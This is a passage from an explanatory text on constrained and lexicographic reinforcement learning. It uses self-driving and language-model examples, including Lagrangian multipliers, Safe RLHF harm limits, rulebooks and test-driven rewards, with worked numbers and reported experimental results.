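A designer who can't say how many hours a collision is worth may still be able to say how many collisions are too many. In constrained reinforcement learning, the agent maximises one return while keeping the average of another quantity, called the cost, at or below a limit d:

maximise J_R(π), subject to J_C(π) ≤ d.

For a car, J_R could be the hours saved per 1,000 km compared with very slow driving, and J_C the number of collisions per 1,000 km. A limit of 0.5 on J_C would match the rough estimate for drunk teenage drivers in section 6.

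The usual method turns the limit back into a penalty. It introduces a multiplier λ, which can't be negative, and combines the two quantities in a formula called the Lagrangian:

L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ·(J_C(π) − d).

The algorithm then alternates between two steps. It improves the policy using the reward R − λC, as if λ were an ordinary weight. Then it measures the cost and updates the multiplier:

new λ = max(0, old λ + η·(J_C − d))

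where η sets the size of the step. The multiplier rises while the cost exceeds the limit and falls when the cost is below it.

Suppose driving with C collisions per 1,000 km saves 10C − 2.5C² hours, so each extra collision saves less time than the last. The best policy for a given λ then has C = (10 − λ)/5, or 0 if λ is above 10. In the table, λ starts at 0, η is 2, and the agent finds the best policy before each update.

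| Update | Multiplier (hours per collision) | Collisions per 1,000 km | Excess over the limit | New multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2.00 | 1.50 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 3.00 | 1.40 | 0.90 | 4.80 |
| 3 | 4.80 | 1.04 | 0.54 | 5.88 |

The multiplier keeps rising towards 7.5, where the collision rate is 0.5. An agent trained from the start with a fixed penalty of 7.5 hours per collision would drive the same way, so the algorithm has found a weight. The designer only had to state a collision rate, which other people can compare with the record of real cars.

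The designer can also read the final multiplier as an exchange rate. Here it equates one collision with 7.5 hours of travel time. Most people would put the figure far higher, which suggests that the limit is too loose.

### Requirements stated as percentages

In *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Roy, Girgis and colleagues used limits to train video game characters. One agent had to reach a goal while looking at a marker 90% of the time, staying off lava 99% of the time and keeping its energy up 99% of the time. They first tried fixed penalties, testing seven sizes for each. With the first two requirements, only 2 of the 49 combinations produced an agent that met both and performed well. With all three, none of the 343 did.

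Suitable weights may still exist, since multipliers that converge are suitable weights. The grid may have been too coarse to include them. The agents in the grid search also had less training, 3 million steps compared with 10 million for agents that later had to meet five limits at once.

In these experiments the cost is 1 when an unwanted event occurs and 0 otherwise, so each limit is a percentage. Other costs make limits harder to choose. Roy and colleagues mention a study whose authors had to train an agent without limits first, to learn what values were typical.

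With five limits, the agent met them all but never learned to reach the goal. Roy and colleagues solved this by also requiring the agent to reach its goal in 99% of episodes.

### Oscillation and impossible limits

If the multiplier changes too quickly, it overshoots. With η = 10 in the car example, it alternates indefinitely between 5 and 10, while the collision rate alternates between 1 and 0. The collision rate averages 0.5, but neither policy is the one the designer wanted. In real training the policy also takes time to respond, so the multiplier can keep rising after it is high enough. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) proposes a different update for language models, intended to make the final policy itself converge.

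Smaller steps don't help when the policy the designer wants is in a dent (section 4). Suppose the designer of the three policies in that section requires an average safety score of at least 0.4. The middle policy meets this limit with a progress score of 0.4. But choosing the fast policy 60% of the time and the parked one 40% also averages 0.4 on safety, with 0.6 on progress. The best solution under the limit is therefore this random mix, and a designer who wants the middle policy has to apply the limit to every trip instead of the average.

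Some limits can't be met. Roy and colleagues gave an agent an impossible limit, never touching the ground, and replaced it with a feasible one after 7.5 million steps. By then the multiplier had grown so large that learning collapsed. Rescaling the weights on the reward and the limits to add up to 1 prevented the collapse. But an impossible limit can still take nearly all the weight, leaving almost none for the main task.

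### Harm below the limit

Under a limit of 0.5 collisions, rates of 0.4 and 0.1 are equally acceptable, so the agent will choose the higher one if it saves any time. Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues observed this in a small grid world in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026). They allowed an agent to step on lava 1% of the time and to have a low battery 1% of the time. As the multipliers adjusted, both rates rose towards 1%, which they describe as the agent using its available budget.

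They wanted this behaviour because it showed that the multipliers were controlling the rates. In a version that added the reward and costs before normalising them (section 6), both rates stayed near zero because normalisation had made the effective penalties larger than the multipliers. A designer who wants fewer lava violations can add a small fixed penalty for each one, but that means choosing a weight.

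### Averages and single cases

Developers of language models use limits too. In Safe RLHF, which Dai and colleagues introduced in 2023, one model scores how helpful a response is and another scores how harmful it is. Training maximises average helpfulness while keeping the average harm score at or below a limit.

Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) point out in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* that a limit on the average score lets very safe responses make up for unsafe ones. Suppose any score above 0 is unsafe, and two responses score −10 and 5. Their average of −2.5 meets a limit of 0, although the second response is unsafe. In one experiment, they started with a model whose average score was within the limit, although nearly half of its responses were unsafe. Further training under this limit did not make the model safer.

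Their solution is to count every negative score as 0, so the two responses score 0 and 5, and the average of 2.5 exceeds the limit of 0. Training on this cost reduced the number of unsafe responses. However, the new average can never be below the limit, so the ordinary update can never lower the multiplier.

A collision count is never negative, so a good trip can't cancel a bad one. But a limit on the average still allows collisions to be concentrated in one kind of trip. If a tenth of a fleet's trips are at night, a limit of one collision per 1,000 trips allows one per 100 at night, as long as the other trips have none. The designer can set a separate limit for night driving, but only if they anticipate the problem.

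*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) limits the whole distribution of harm. For every level of harm, the trained model must be no more likely than a reference model to exceed it. In the paper's tests, this produced less harmful responses than Safe RLHF, with competitive helpfulness. The limit also covers rare, severe harms, but only relative to the reference model, which may be unsafe. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes another variant, HC-RLHF, which requires high confidence that the model meets its limit.

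### Limits compared with sums and products

Girgis and colleagues also compared limits with other rewards for driving. They took a three-billion-parameter model that had learned from human driving and trained it further in several ways. The benchmark, NAVSIM-v2, multiplies pass-or-fail requirements by a weighted average of progress, comfort and similar terms. For the versions with limits, the target was to meet each of three requirements in 99% of scenes: no at-fault collision, staying on the drivable area and driving in the right direction. GRPO is the training method from section 6, and PPO is an older alternative.

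| Training | Score, real scenes | Score, synthetic scenes | No at-fault collision | On drivable area | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 0.651 | 0.444 | 95.3% | 78.9% | 0.836 |
| GRPO on the benchmark's own score | 0.612 | 0.381 | 89.7% | 80.0% | 0.944 |
| GRPO on the best weighted sum | 0.623 | 0.385 | 93.2% | 76.5% | 0.890 |
| PPO with limits | 0.737 | 0.536 | 98.6% | 89.1% | 0.721 |
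| GRPO with limits | 0.774 | 0.516 | 95.7% | 92.8% | 0.796 |

The last three columns are for real scenes. Training with limits gave a higher benchmark score than training on the score itself. Girgis and colleagues explain that a product gives no useful signal once a car fails any requirement, whereas a limit still rewards partial improvement.

The limits were not fully met, however. Under GRPO, the share of scenes without an at-fault collision rose only from 95.3% to 95.7%, and most of the gain came from staying on the road. The test scenes were deliberately difficult, and meeting a limit in training doesn't guarantee meeting it elsewhere. The comparison with weighted sums covers only two sets of weights, each normalised in two ways.

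In a second experiment, models answered school mathematics problems as briefly as possible, with limits on wrong answers and bad formatting. A seven-billion-parameter model got 88.7% of answers right, using 257 tokens on average. NVIDIA's GDPO (section 6) got 76.8% right with 127 tokens. The limit on wrong answers keeps the model from giving up correct answers for shorter ones during training. Girgis and colleagues say they don't mean that correctness matters only up to a threshold.

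### Safety strictly before progress

Lexicographic ordering works like alphabetical order, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same. A designer who ranks safety before progress prefers the safest policy and compares progress only among equally safe policies.

The obvious objection is that this gives up any amount of progress for even a negligible gain in safety. Consider three ways to cross a busy junction.

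| Action | Chance of a trip without a collision | Length of trip |
|---|---|---|
| Wait until the road is empty | 99.990% | 40 minutes |
| Wait for a normal gap | 99.985% | 20 minutes |
| Pull out at once | 99.000% | 19 minutes |

Strict priority selects the first action, which adds 20 minutes to avoid a 1-in-20,000 chance of a collision. If staying parked were an option, the car would never set out (section 4).

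Practical methods relax the rule. In a thresholded ordering, which dates back to Gábor, Kalmár and Szepesvári (1998), safety counts only up to a set level. With a threshold of 99.98%, the first two actions are treated as equally safe, so the car takes the faster one. If no action reached the threshold, the car would choose the safest, whereas a multiplier would keep rising.

*Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022) uses a tolerance, τ, instead. The agent keeps every action whose safety is within τ of the best available, then picks the one that makes the most progress. A tolerance of 0.01 percentage points also selects the normal gap. Unlike a limit or a threshold, a tolerance doesn't require the designer to know in advance how safe the car can be.

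The agent applies the tolerance at every decision, so small losses can add up. Skalse and colleagues prove that the total loss on the first objective is eventually at most τ/(1 − γ), where τ is the tolerance and γ is the discount factor. With a discount factor of 0.99, this limit is 100 times the tolerance, so a tolerance of 0.01 percentage points could lead to a loss of one percentage point.

Another of their algorithms links this approach to limits. It first trains the agent for safety and records the level k that the agent reaches, then maximises progress while keeping safety above k − τ. It enforces this limit with multipliers, so the algorithm sets both the limit and the weight.

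The results were mixed. In a large grid world with unsafe squares, the safest agent earned no reward, though two other lexicographic agents combined good safety with the most reward. In a simulated junction with dense traffic, agents trained by every method had about as many collisions as one acting at random, but they still learned to reach their destination more often. Skalse and colleagues call this failing gracefully, but a designer who puts safety first would probably prefer that a real car not drive.

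### Rulebooks

A strict order also requires the designer to rank every pair of objectives. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes a more flexible system from the self-driving company nuTonomy. Each rule has a measure of how badly a trip breaks it, such as the time spent above the limit for a speed rule, or the kinetic energy transferred to people's bodies for a rule against harming them. These measures still distinguish between options when every option breaks some rule.

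The designer ranks some rules and can leave others unranked. Trip A is at least as good as trip B if, for every rule that A breaks more badly than B does, B breaks a higher-ranked rule more badly than A does.

| Path | Blocked | Crosses the lane line | Passes too close |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop behind the vehicle | Yes | No | Yes |
| Squeeze past within the lane | No | No | Yes |
| Cross the line and pass wide | No | Yes | No |

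If the rule against being blocked ranks highest, both ways of passing are better than stopping. Neither way of passing is better than the other until someone ranks lane-keeping against clearance. A single score would have to put one above the other or treat them as equal (section 6). A car has to choose, though, so nuTonomy's developers add rankings until they have a complete order.

One of Censi and colleagues' tests shows a drawback of strict ranking. Two vehicles suddenly appear ahead, one in each lane, and the car can't avoid hitting one of them. If all collisions count the same, the car swerves into the opposite lane, where it has more distance to brake and hits at a lower speed. If avoiding collisions that are the car's fault ranks above avoiding other collisions, the car stays in its lane and hits at a higher speed. A strict ranking would require this no matter how large the difference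 between the two impact speeds.

The company's cars used about 15 rules. Censi and colleagues estimated that covering all the rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including "do not scare farm animals", in about a dozen priority groups. They put human safety at the top but regard the order of the other groups as open to discussion, and they want public regulation to settle the most important priorities. Weights can still be used within a group. In one example, they add a penalty for changing lanes near a junction to a constant times a penalty for turning, and the constant affects which path the car takes.

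### A ranking turned back into weights

Abouelazm and colleagues based their 2025 driving reward on rulebooks, but converted the ranking into a weighted sum. Progress has a weight of 1, driving style 0.25 and comfort 0.0625, while the outcomes that end a trip have a weight of 50. Because these are still weights, enough progress can make up for a crash. At the desired speed, a collision subtracts about 42 points and each step of progress adds 0.67, so 63 steps of driving offset a crash if we ignore discounting and the smaller terms.

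Their experiments compared the reward with and without its penalty for risky situations. Their picture of a car that collides with an obstacle instead of waiting (section 6) illustrates an argument from Knox and colleagues, not an experimental result.

| Traffic density | Collisions without the risk term | Collisions with it | Left the road without it | Left the road with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
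| 0.5 | 35.5% | 19.6% | 0.2% | 7.3% |
| 0.75 | 53.9% | 30.5% | 0.1% | 8.9% |
| 1.0 | 62.7% | 38.8% | 0.0% | 12.8% |

The 21% average reduction in collisions quoted in section 6 matches this table's average fall in percentage points. In relative terms, collisions fell by about 40%. But the car left the road much more often, which offset up to half of the improvement. Abouelazm and colleagues call this a necessary trade-off, although leaving the road and colliding are both in the top priority group.

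### Pass-fail tests

Yu, Wu and Ke (2026), in *Test-driven Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Control*, replace the reward with two kinds of test. Pass-fail tests define success, which is again a conjunction. Indicative tests give numbers, such as speed, that guide learning. The algorithm compares pairs of trajectories as follows:

1. If both pass every pass-fail test, they are equally good.
2. Otherwise, the one that passes more tests is better.
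3. If they pass the same number, the algorithm compares them on the hardest test first, meaning the one that past trajectories passed least often.
4. If they still tie, it compares the indicative tests, starting with the least optimised.

It then learns a reward from these comparisons, much as section 9 described for human choices.

In one task, a simulated two-legged robot has to run at a speed of 8 with its torso upright and at a height of at least 1.2. The simulator's own reward gives height three times the weight of uprightness, but the agent trained on it stayed upright and ran with its torso too low. The test-driven agent ran as fast and met both posture requirements, though its posture and speed varied more. Test-driven training matched or beat hand-written rewards on the main tasks with one learning algorithm, but with PPO it did much worse on some of them.

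The second step could cause trouble in driving. Suppose the tests are no collision, arrival within 30 minutes and at most two hard stops. A fast, smooth trip with a collision passes two tests, while a slow, jerky trip with no collision passes only one, so the algorithm ranks the trip with the collision higher. This doesn't matter if the agent eventually passes all three tests, but if the tests conflict, the designer has given them equal weights without meaning to.

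### What the designer still has to decide

| Method | What the designer states | What still needs judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Limit | An acceptable rate of harm | Which trips to average over, and whether less harm is better below the limit |
| Strict order with a tolerance | A ranking and a tolerance | How much safety to give up at each decision, whatever the gain in progress |
| Rulebook | A measure for each rule and a partial ranking | Rankings between unranked rules, and weights within a group |
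| Ranking turned into weights | A ranking and the ratio between levels | The penalty for a crash |
| Pass-fail tests | A threshold for each test | What to do when the agent can't pass them all |

Limits and weights also respond differently when conditions change. Suppose winter doubles the car's collision rate at every speed in the first example. With a fixed penalty of 7.5 hours per collision, the car slows down until it has no collisions, because the time saved by driving faster no longer makes up for the added collisions. With a limit of 0.5, the multiplier settles at about 4.4 hours, so the car gives up less time to avoid a collision in winter than in summer, which is hard to justify if a collision is equally bad in both seasons. A designer with a good estimate of the harm should therefore fix the penalty, and use a limit when people have agreed on the acceptable rate itself, as in a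 safety regulation.
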